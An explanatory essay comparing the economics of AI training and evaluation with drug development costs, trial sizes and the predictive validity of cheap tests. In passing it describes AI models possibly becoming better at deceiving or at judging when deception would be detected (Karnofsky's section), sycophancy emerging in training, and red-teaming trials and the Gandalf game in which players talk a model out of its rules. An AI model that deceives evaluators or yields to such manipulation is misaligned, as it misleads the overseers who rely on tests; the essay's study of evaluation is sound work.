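# Cheap testing and costly retraining: AI development compared with the economics of drug development

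## What is being compared, and why does it matter where the cost falls?

Drug companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) both spend heavily before they have a product to sell, but at different stages. Once a drug company has a working manufacturing process, it can make another tablet for very little, but the clinical trials needed to find out what the tablet does in people last years and take up a large part of the budget. AI developers are in nearly the opposite position. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The trained model is a file, so the developer can copy it exactly, run the copies side by side and put many thousands of questions to them for a small fraction of the cost of training.

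Cheap testing seems to favour AI. If people learn whether a product is safe by testing it, an industry with cheap tests should learn faster than one with expensive tests. Whether it does depends on what people can learn from testing a finished model, which is hard to judge without knowing something about how models and medicines are developed.

### From random numbers to a finished model

A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights start at random values, and during training an algorithm adjusts them to bring the model's output closer to its target. A training run is one complete execution of this process. Developers usually carry out many small experimental runs before the final training run, which produces the released model.

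Most companies disclose little about their training runs. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception, documenting six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 380 billion weights. In pretraining, it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage took most of the computing power, so the team settled the key decisions beforehand in small experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

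Midtraining came next. It continued the same prediction exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. Developers use the word loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training. It typically mixes specialised data with general data, and it is shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

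In post-training, developers turn a predictor of text into something that follows instructions and completes tasks. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five versions of its model, each in a separate field, such as search or scientific reasoning. In this method, the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the outcome, and the algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one and finished with training on demonstrations. All this took about 13 days. Developers commonly alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

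Retraining means repeating all or part of a training run, usually with one thing changed. Its cost depends on which stage changes, because each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. A developer can change the demonstrations used at the end of training and keep the results of every earlier stage, but has to start over if they suspect a problem with the pretraining data.

Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, make a partial rerun possible. Developers can resume training from a checkpoint. They can also test checkpoints as they would a finished model, to follow a behaviour as it develops.

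The result of training also depends on chance. A number called the random seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training text, so the same code and data yield a different model when the seed changes. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five small model sizes, with only the seed differing between runs of the same size. They warn that conclusions from a single run can mislead. A developer who can afford only one final training run sees only one of the models that different seeds could have produced.

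An evaluation tests a trained model's abilities or behaviour without changing its weights, so developers can repeat it, vary it, or let outsiders run it without using up the model. The results may not predict how the model behaves in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in tests before release but worse in real conditions.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

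Drug development begins with the nonclinical stage, in which laboratory and animal studies answer basic questions about safety. Before giving the drug to people, the company must send a regulator the results, manufacturing information, and a plan for the trials. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Human trials then proceed in phases, which the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, describes as follows.

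| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and plan phase 3 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit; detect rare or long-term side effects |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Monitor safety in wider use |

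According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

Phase 3 supplies most of the safety data, largely because it tests the drug on more people. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in a thousand. The chance of seeing at least one case is about 18% if 200 people take the drug and about 95% if 3,000 do. A trial of that size can still miss rarer reactions, which is one reason monitoring continues after approval. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* states that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved.

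Maximilian Schons, a physician who has worked in clinical trials, bases a proposal on the same arithmetic in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024). Developers often ask a handful of experts to try to get a model to show a dangerous ability, such as helping with a biological weapon. Schons wants developers to set the number of attempts by statistical calculation, as clinical trials do. If 3,000 independent teams of a given skill and budget try and none succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such teams would succeed.

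Schons compares the two industries' budgets, independent checks, scope of product approval, and rigour of testing. He argues that AI companies spend far too small a share of their budgets on assurance. He then matches the stages of development in each industry. Early research and testing look much alike, but he finds nothing in AI that corresponds to controlled trials in people, and he places public test versions of AI products alongside phase 4. He also sees a limit to the comparison. Drug trials test for harm to the people who take the drug and were never meant to show how someone might use a product against others, which is a large part of the worry about AI.

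### Knowing the model and knowing the method

Schons's 3,000 attempts would teach people a good deal about one model but much less about the next. Knowing what a trained model does lets a developer decide whether to release it. A developer who also knows what the training method tends to produce, and which parts of the method cause which behaviour, can form an expectation about a model that does not exist yet and has some idea what to change if a model turns out badly.

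Drug makers similarly distinguish between the product and the process that makes it. The international *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (European Medicines Agency, 2017) states that quality "cannot be tested into products" and that manufacturers have to build it in by design.

The case of valsartan, a common blood pressure medicine, involves both kinds of knowledge. In June 2018 regulators learned that some valsartan contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. FDA chemists developed a test for the impurity, and the agency began collecting samples of every valsartan product on the American market. About a year later, the FDA's *Statement on the agency's ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue* reported that the agency had found 43 medicines in valsartan's class free of such impurities. This is knowledge of the product, which establishes which tablets a patient can keep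 taking but not where the NDMA came from.

The European Medicines Agency's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) describes how NDMA could form. Manufacturers used sodium nitrite to destroy a reactive leftover from an earlier step. The mixture could also contain a solvent, dimethylformamide, which can break down into dimethylamine. Under acidic or hot conditions, the nitrite and dimethylamine could form NDMA. This explanation led the agency's scientific committee to ask for data on four related medicines made using the same reaction, and the data confirmed NDMA in some batches.

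It also explained why the NDMA went undetected for so long. Gottlieb and Woodcock, then the FDA's commissioner and its head of drug evaluation, wrote in *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation* that nobody had expected the process to create NDMA at such levels, so manufacturers would not have tested for it and inspectors would have found nothing in the records. Product testing still deserves some credit, because the inquiry began when the Chinese company that made the active ingredient detected NDMA in it, before anyone could explain how it had formed.

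*K2-Horizon* describes a comparable pair of findings for AI, one about a particular model and one about the training method. When the K2 Team evaluated its merged model, it found gaps, including unfamiliar formats in the software that connects a model to its tools, and it aimed the last round of training at them. The team also reports that extensive training on long tasks makes small models prone to repetitive loops, and it added a brief corrective stage for two of its smaller models. People who plan to train a small model of their own can use this second finding. Tests of one finished model could reveal the looping, but showing that the long tasks caused it requires comparing models that had more and less of that training.

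Testing can also teach developers about the training method, because they can test checkpoints saved during training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, through the training stages of several open models. One measure compares a checkpoint's pattern across individual test questions with the finished model's, on a scale where 1 is the finished model's own pattern. Checkpoints from pretraining scored at most 0.15. After the part of post-training in which a model learns from preferred and rejected answers, two variants of OLMo-3 7B scored 0.91 and 0.92. The study thus needed no new training run to locate the stage at which the pattern forms.

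They did not isolate the ingredient within that stage. Doing so requires training models that differ in one known respect. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses two collections of such models. The first contains ten models trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds. The second keeps the seed and settings fixed and covers 25 mixtures of training data. Together, they let researchers test whether a difference between mixtures is larger than chance alone would produce. The models in the first collection have 410 million weights each, about a thousandth as many as the largest K2 model, which is small enough for a research group to train ten of them.

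### What cheap testing might leave out

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety researchers could simply test a system and be fairly confident in it if the test went well. If the test went badly, they would try another way of developing the system and test again. He thinks car safety research works roughly like this, and he counts medical research among the fields where tests give good evidence about the real world.

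In the loop he describes, testing the system is cheap, but trying another way of developing it is expensive because it means retraining. The cost of retraining depends on how early in the run the change comes.

Karnofsky's own doubts are about the test. Suppose developers change the training of a very capable system to make it less deceptive, and then observe fewer cases of deception. The change may have made the system more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when deception would be detected. Even a thousand more tests of the same kind might not show which. Karnofsky suggests looking inside the system as one way to find out. Another might be to consider how the training was changed, if researchers knew from other runs what that kind of change usually does.

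An AI developer could test every new model thoroughly and hold back the bad ones without ever learning why they were bad. Drug regulators approve medicines largely on evidence of what the product does in patients, and doctors have long prescribed drugs whose workings nobody fully understood. But a drug company sells the same molecule for years, so a trial's findings stay useful, and a change to the product can call for new studies. AI developers replace their models often. Chemists can also repeat a suspect reaction with one reagent changed for much less than a large trial costs, while AI developers would have to repeat training, which is the most expensive thing they do.

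Cheap testing is an advantage that no drug company has, if safety depends on knowledge of the model. But if safety depends on knowledge of the training method, cheap testing may help less than it seems to, because the relevant cost is that of changing the method and retraining, or of running a smaller experiment that predicts the result.

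## Where does the money go in drug development, and what does it teach about safety?

Drug companies also choose between cheap tests of uncertain value and expensive ones that come closer to measuring the outcome that matters. They rarely publish what they spend on each, so economists have to estimate it, and their estimates depend a good deal on which costs they include.

In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) used databases of thousands of clinical trial contracts to find the average cost per patient, then combined it with the usual number of patients and trials to estimate the cost of developing a drug. Their averages for a new drug, in 2018 dollars, are as follows.

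| Stage | Outlay ($ million) | Patients per trial | Cost per patient ($) | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 11.8 | – | – | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 7.1 | 51 | 81,000 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 21.0 | 235 | 59,000 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 89.3 | 630 | 53,000 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 2.6 | – | – | 88.3% |
| Phase 4 | 40.9 | 708 | 35,000 | – |
| Total | 172.7 | | | |

Phase 3 takes about half the money because it enrols so many people. Each patient costs less than in phase 1, but a phase 3 trial has twelve times as many patients, and a company typically runs about three such trials for one drug.

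### Three ways of counting

The $172.7 million is the outlay on a drug that succeeds at every stage, and few do. Multiplying the five chances in the table gives 8.5%, so a company has to start with about twelve candidates for each one that reaches the market. (The FDA's guide for patients is much gloomier about phase 3.)

Sertkaya and colleagues account for the cost of failed drugs by dividing the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering that stage will eventually win approval. A drug entering phase 3 has a 58% chance, so the cost of phase 3 rises from $89.3 million to about $154 million. A drug entering the nonclinical stage has only an 8.5% chance, so the cost of that stage rises from $11.8 million to about $139 million. The adjusted costs of all the stages total $515.8 million.

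They then add the cost of capital, which is the return a company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. They set it at 11% a year after inflation. In their timeline, nonclinical work begins almost ten years before approval. A dollar spent in that stage counts as about $2.50 by the time the drug is approved, compared with about $1.24 for a dollar spent in phase 3. Including the cost of capital brings the total to $879.3 million.

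| Share of total cost | Outlay | With failures | With failures and capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 6.8% | 27.0% | 40.2% |
| Phases 1 to 3 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Phase 3 alone | 52% | 30% | 22% |
| FDA review | 1.5% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Phase 4 | 23.7% | 7.9% | 4.0% |

The row for phase 3 alone is calculated from the study's figures, and the other rows are its published shares. Human trials before approval cost more than everything else combined on all three counts. Phase 3 alone leads at first, but once the total includes failures and capital, the laboratory and animal stage costs nearly twice as much as phase 3.

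An investor deciding whether to fund a drug needs the cost estimate that includes capital. The estimate that includes failed drugs but leaves out capital seems better for judging what companies pay to learn about drugs, because they learn about harm from drugs that fail as well as from those that succeed. The cost of capital mostly reflects how long money is tied up, and it would shrink if the same tests took less time.

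The cost of a cancer drug depends heavily on what is counted. The average outlay on one is $84.7 million, about half the figure for all drugs. But only 4.1% of candidates succeed, and the cost rises to $1.2 billion when failures and the cost of capital are included.

The nonclinical share, 27.0%, is the weakest number in the table. Data on what companies spend per candidate before human trials are sparse, so Sertkaya and colleagues assumed a ratio from an earlier study by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, which had put that spending at 44.6% of spending on human trials. They multiplied the 60.5% share for phases 1 to 3 by that ratio to get 27.0%. An estimate from 2012 had put nonclinical costs substantially lower.

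In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND compared the research spending that 268 companies reported to investors with the number of patients in their trials and the months each patient took part. They then applied the resulting cost per patient-month to 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median direct cost was $150 million and the mean $369 million. Including the cost of capital and failed drugs raised the median to $708 million and the mean to $1.31 billion. Leaving out two unusually expensive drugs cut the higher mean by about a quarter, so the median probably better describes a typical drug.

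Older estimates vary even more. Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, found figures from $944 million to $2.8 billion in 2019 dollars, all including the cost of failures. Some of the variation comes from differences in the data. DiMasi's group used confidential surveys of ten companies and estimated an outlay of $1.4 billion per approved drug, as Jayasundara, Hollis and colleagues (2019) note in *Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs*. A study of ten companies' public filings estimated $648 million for a cancer drug. The share spent on human trials varies less, at 50 to 58% of the total in the few studies with a breakdown that Simoens and Huys found.

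### What each stage reveals about harm

How well animal studies predict harm in people has been in dispute for decades, and both sides have figures to cite. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), several of whom belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments, collect some of these figures in *Six decades of evidence*. In one often-cited study, animals had shown 71% of the toxic effects that appeared in people, while rodents alone had shown 43%.

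An industry consortium's study of 182 drugs found that animals had shown 48% of the harms that later appeared in people. When animals showed a harm, people did too in 43% of cases, and when animals showed none, people also showed none in 86% of cases.

The consortium's figures imply that a given kind of harm appeared in people about 20% of the time, so the chance that a drug would not cause it was already about 80% without animal testing. A clean result in animals raised that chance only to 86%. A bad result was more informative, since it raised the chance of harm from about 20% to 43%.

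Liu and Fan (2026), who work for the drug company Johnson & Johnson, compared animal and human findings for 7,565 drugs in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*. They found the same lopsidedness in this far larger collection. They used likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a finding in animals should shift the estimated risk to people. A ratio of 1 means no shift, and a ratio above 10 counts as strong evidence. For conventional small-molecule drugs, the ratio was 16.1 for a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells and 21.5 for constipation. The vague label "hepatotoxicity", or liver damage, had a ratio of only 2.2 across all drugs. Fatigue was also a weak predictor, and psychiatric problems made up less than 1% of animal findings, presumably because animals cannot report their moods. For most kinds of harm, a clean result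 in animals barely lowered the estimated risk to people.

These studies cannot include the drugs that companies abandoned because of animal test results. Some would have injured volunteers and others might have been harmless, but nobody tested them in people. Animal testing may therefore prevent more harm than the figures show, or lead companies to discard more good drugs.

Animal results also help set the first human dose, usually with a tenfold safety margin. A phase 1 trial with about 50 participants will then usually reveal side effects that affect one person in ten, but few of the rare ones.

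### How rare a harm can a trial rule out?

Statisticians have a short formula for this, the rule of three. Suppose each patient who takes a drug has a probability *p* of suffering some reaction. The chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If no cases appear among *n* patients, we can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 3/*n*.

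Three phase 3 trials of 630 people each have 1,890 participants in total. Many trials compare the drug with a placebo, and patients who took the placebo provide no evidence about the drug's rare reactions. If half the participants took the drug and none of those 945 suffers the reaction, the upper limit on its risk is 3/945, or one in 315. Counting all 1,890 participants would wrongly halve the limit to one in 630. A drug with a risk just under one in 315 would harm about 3,000 of the first million people to take it.

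Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, studied 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and counted how many people had taken each one before approval. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. By the rule of three, a reaction that affects one patient in 111 could go unseen among 333 people. The median for all medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. The growing share of orphan medicines may partly explain the fall. They made up 35% of approvals between 2011 and 2023, compared with about 20% in the decade before, according to *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*.

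Harms that develop slowly are harder to rule out. For medicines that people will take for years, an international guideline recommends that at least 1,000 people take the drug before approval, but only 100 of them for a full year. A reaction that takes a year to develop could affect 3% of patients and still not appear among those 100. Bouwman and colleagues point out that the guideline gives no reasons for its thresholds.

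The rule also makes trials seem better at detecting harm than they are, because it applies only to reactions that would hardly ever happen without the drug. Suppose instead that 1% of patients on placebo have a heart attack during a trial and the drug raises the figure to 1.5%. With 945 patients in each group, one would expect about nine heart attacks on placebo and 14 on the drug, and chance alone often produces a gap of five. The trials could easily miss this risk, even though one extra heart attack for every 200 patients is above the one-in-315 limit.

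Some safety risks that trials miss emerge after approval. Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Most trials behind such approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's report on the study. Over an average of almost 12 years, there were three withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 FDA safety communications. Some drugs had more than one of these, and *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of the drugs needed significant safety action. Downing told Pharmacy Times in *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* that the risks emerged four years after approval on average.

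The proportion is higher for drugs that reach the market on early evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning, and withdrew two for safety reasons.

Only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn. Most of the later discoveries changed what doctors knew about using a drug but left it on sale. These discoveries also cost the developer comparatively little. Some came from Phase 4 studies, but others came from reports about patients taking the drug as ordinary treatment, which no research budget pays for.

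### What a company buys with a trial

Companies run trials to show both that a drug works and that it is safe, so only part of their spending on trials is the price of the safety findings. American law has required proof of both since 1962, as Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) recount in *Need for NAMs*. The FDA generally expects at least two well-controlled trials, and *When failure should be the option* describes phase 3 as the definitive assessment of how effective a drug is compared with the standard treatment.

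The reasons drugs fail support the same conclusion. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* cites data on 174 drug projects that failed between phase 2 and submission to regulators from 2013 to 2015 and whose companies gave a reason. Of these, 52% failed because the drug did not work well enough and 24% because of safety, including drugs whose effective dose was too close to a harmful one.

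Safety is an even less common reason for stopping individual trials. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classifies 28,561 stopped trials and attributes 3.4% of the stops to safety or side effects, 7.6% to negative results such as a lack of benefit, and 37% to a shortage of participants. Safety stops were relatively more common in phase 1, the cheapest human phase. A trial that runs to the end and finds tolerable side effects also produces safety knowledge, so the small number of safety stops does not mean that the trials taught little about safety.

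Most of the $89.3 million for phase 3 serves to test both safety and efficacy, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them. A company that cared only about efficacy would still have to recruit and treat the same patients, and could record their side effects for a modest extra sum. If it cared only about safety, it could drop many of the measurements but would still have to give the drug to a lot of people for a long time. The full cost of the trials is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the cost of learning about safety from them.

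Regulators also find it hard to judge evidence of safety and efficacy separately, because how much harm is acceptable depends on how much good the drug does. Bouwman and colleagues found that a median of 588 people had taken a new cancer drug before approval, compared with 9,772 for a vaccine. Regulators can tolerate more uncertainty about a drug for a deadly disease than about an injection for healthy people. But vaccine trials also have to be large to show efficacy, because only a few participants will be exposed to the infection.

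### Why many cheap tests can be worth less than one good one

Because human trials are so expensive, companies have tried to screen out more bad candidates beforehand. Through the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold, and the cost of testing molecules against a biological target has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost per approved drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010.

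Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation that turns on predictive validity, meaning how well the ranking of candidates on a cheap test matches their ranking on the outcome that matters. Their model gives every candidate two scores. *Y* is its result on the cheap test, and *R* is how well it would do in the end, for example with regulators. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, stands for predictive validity. The company keeps candidates whose *Y* is above a threshold *y*. A candidate is truly good if its *R* is above a threshold *r*. The share of kept candidates that are good is then

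P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*).

A company with cheaper tests can screen more candidates and set the threshold *y* higher, keeping only the top scorers. This helps if the top scorers are good drugs, but when ρ is low, a higher threshold mostly selects candidates that score well for other reasons.

Suppose one candidate in a hundred is good and the company keeps the 1% that score highest on a test. According to the formula, about 5.5% of those kept will be good if the test has a correlation of 0.3, and about 3.4% if the correlation is 0.2. To get back to 5.5% with the weaker test, the company would have to keep only the top one in about 5,000, which means testing some fifty times as many candidates for each one it keeps. A drop of 0.1 in the correlation therefore cancels a fiftyfold cut in the cost of each test. Scannell and Bosley conclude that a change of this size can offset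 a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of tests, and they suspect that many people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice.

Extra testing helps a company most when its test is already good, and less of it is needed to make up for a given drop in the test's quality. In the same example, a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the share of good candidates from about 19% to 13%, and about four times as much testing makes up the loss.

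Running several mediocre tests in a row does not make up for the lack of an accurate one. In an example from Scannell and Bosley, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test has a threshold that only the top tenth exceed. With one test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the real outcome, the company screens 14 candidates for every good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. The single accurate test also lets through a smaller proportion of bad drugs. Adding a second test can make the results worse if it correlates closely with the first test and only loosely with the real outcome. The same danger would apply to a battery of similar AI evaluations.

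The model shows that declining predictive validity could explain the rising cost of drugs, but it is harder to establish that it did. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the most predictive laboratory and animal models led to effective treatments and were then no longer needed, which left researchers with poor models of the diseases that remain. They call this a hypothesis, and they admit that estimates of predictive validity are educated guesses at best. Measuring predictive validity precisely would require putting many drug candidates through the cheap test and then giving all of them to people, including the ones that failed.

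## How do the costs of testing a model and of training it again compare?

An AI developer can test any model it has saved, including failures, whereas a drug company cannot give its rejected candidates to patients just to check its laboratory tests. The developer pays mainly for the computing time the model takes to respond. This used to cost so little compared with training that people discussing the cost of AI mostly ignored it. Testing has become more expensive with the spread of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, but most tests still cost a tiny fraction of what training does.

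### What one evaluation costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests AI agents on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) and records the cost of every attempt. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That averages $1.84 an attempt, or about $4,400 to test one model on all nine benchmarks. An independent reproduction cost $46,000.

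These averages conceal an enormous spread. The article gives the following prices for evaluating one model or agent once.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode | 338 scientific programming problems | 0.12 to 625 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | 0.31 to 180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | 4 to 1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 7.80 to 2,829 |
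| MLE-Bench | 75 machine learning competitions | about 5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | about 9,500 |

Part of the spread comes from the price of the model. Developers charge by the token, and when the article appeared, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much of the rest comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what information it receives at each step. Small changes to the scaffold can multiply the cost tenfold, often without improving the results. On a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of them, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

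Many published scores rest on a single attempt at each task, which makes unreliable agents look better than they are. On one customer service benchmark, success can fall from 60% in a single attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times out of eight. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would pass this stricter test on only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of tasks. The 25% therefore suggests that the agent could do some tasks reliably and passed others partly by luck, which one attempt per task could not have shown. Attempting every task eight times would raise the Leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.

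Sums like these matter a good deal to universities, journalists and others who try to check a company's claims from outside. Running six models on PaperBench three times each would cost more than $150,000, which is a minor expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

Prices are also falling. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has dropped by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. But some of that drop presumably comes from newer models that match older ones for less money. Someone who needs to know how a particular model behaves has to test that model and pay what it costs to run.

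### Where testers can economise

Researchers have found ways to shorten tests that consist of fixed questions and short answers. The best-known example is a shortened version of HELM, a large collection of such tests from Stanford University. According to the Hugging Face article, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation HELM requires by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order.

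This works because most questions add little to a ranking. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them. Many of the others separate the same strong models from the same weak ones. Statisticians can estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it divides strong models from weak ones, then use a model's answers to a few well-chosen questions to predict its score on the rest. In one case, answers to 100 questions predicted scores on a 14,000-question test with an error of about 2%.

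There is much less to cut from agent benchmarks. Some have only 50 tasks, and a single task can take hundreds of steps. The same agent may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers need repeated attempts, whereas one short answer is enough for a fixed question. The best method the article reports keeps only tasks that earlier agents passed 30 to 70% of the time, because results vary most in that range. If agents pass a task with probability *p*, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a task they pass half the time and less than 0.05 for one they pass 95% of the time. Dropping the easiest and hardest tasks cuts the cost of testing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the agents' ranking.

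These savings apply to ranking models by ability, but a safety test often has a different purpose, such as estimating how often a model gives dangerous advice. If a model answered all 14,000 questions in a representative set harmlessly, a tester could conclude by the rule of three that the rate is below about one in 4,700. With only 100 questions, the tester could conclude only that it is below about 3%. A short test that ranks models well might therefore miss rare dangerous advice.

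### Tests that cost much more

Some evaluations require training. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets from physics and biology simulations, which researchers use to compare neural network designs. Testing a new design means training it on each dataset at five different settings, for 12 hours each time. That takes 80 training runs and 960 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and costs about $2,400. Testing the design costs 80 times as much as training it once. Nobody has a general method for shortening such a test, because the testers have nothing to measure until the training is finished. But the models are small, so the test is cheap by a frontier developer's standards.

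Testing can also cost more than training when researchers track a behaviour through many checkpoints. The research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 small models in its Pythia collection, or 2,464 in all. Perlitz and colleagues warned that evaluating these checkpoints might cost more than pretraining the models had.

With larger models, the main problem is deciding how long to let an agent work. Testers usually limit the number of tokens it can use, and a low limit can make a capable model look weak. *More compute, more capability* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports how scores changed as the limit was raised. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. No model completed one simulated attack, which would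 take a human expert about 20 hours, until the limit reached 30 million.

The limit also affects estimates of how capable the best models are. AISI estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. An official who saw only the cheaper result would badly underestimate what the model could do for someone willing to spend more. Larger allowances did not help on a benchmark of health questions, where models have no good way to check their work and every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

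AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. At $15 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs $750, and one that uses a billion costs $15,000. Eight billion-token attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $12 million. Discounts for text the model rereads would lower these figures, and the higher price of output would raise them.

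Long tasks also need human baselines, because an agent's score is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled people do on the same work. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, gives people and agents up to eight hours on each of seven research engineering tasks. The computing for one pass costs at most about $840. But METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts, which would take 568 hours at eight hours each. The same number of attempts at a 40-hour task would take 2,840 hours, well over a working year for one person. Testers can reuse a baseline for later models until the tasks become too easy for those models.

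The most expensive proposal uses people as attackers. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, Schons estimates the cost of a trial with 3,000 teams, the number needed to limit the risk of misuse to one in a thousand. He bases each team's budget on a policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The policy treated a dangerous ability as a serious concern if someone could draw it out for 1% of what the model cost to train. Schons estimates this budget at about $1 million per team, so the trial would cost about $3 billion, a hundred times his figure for a phase 3 drug trial.

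Under this estimate, if each of the 3,000 teams spends 1% of the training cost, testing costs thirty times as much as training, whatever the training cost is. A weaker guarantee, that fewer than one team in a hundred would succeed, needs only 300 teams but still costs three times as much as training.

Trials with less capable attackers are much cheaper. Schons suggests 300,000 attempts by amateurs with up to $1,000 each, which would cost at most $300 million and put an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the risk. He also points to Gandalf, an online game with more than a million sessions in which players try to talk a model out of following its rules. Such players could make many attempts for little money, but their results would be weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a large budget and a year to work.

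### The price of a training run

Few developers publish what their training runs cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates the cost from the amount of arithmetic involved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give its formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each weight the model uses on each token of text. A model that uses a trillion weights per token and trains on about 17 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 10²⁶ operations. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their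 time waiting for data. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

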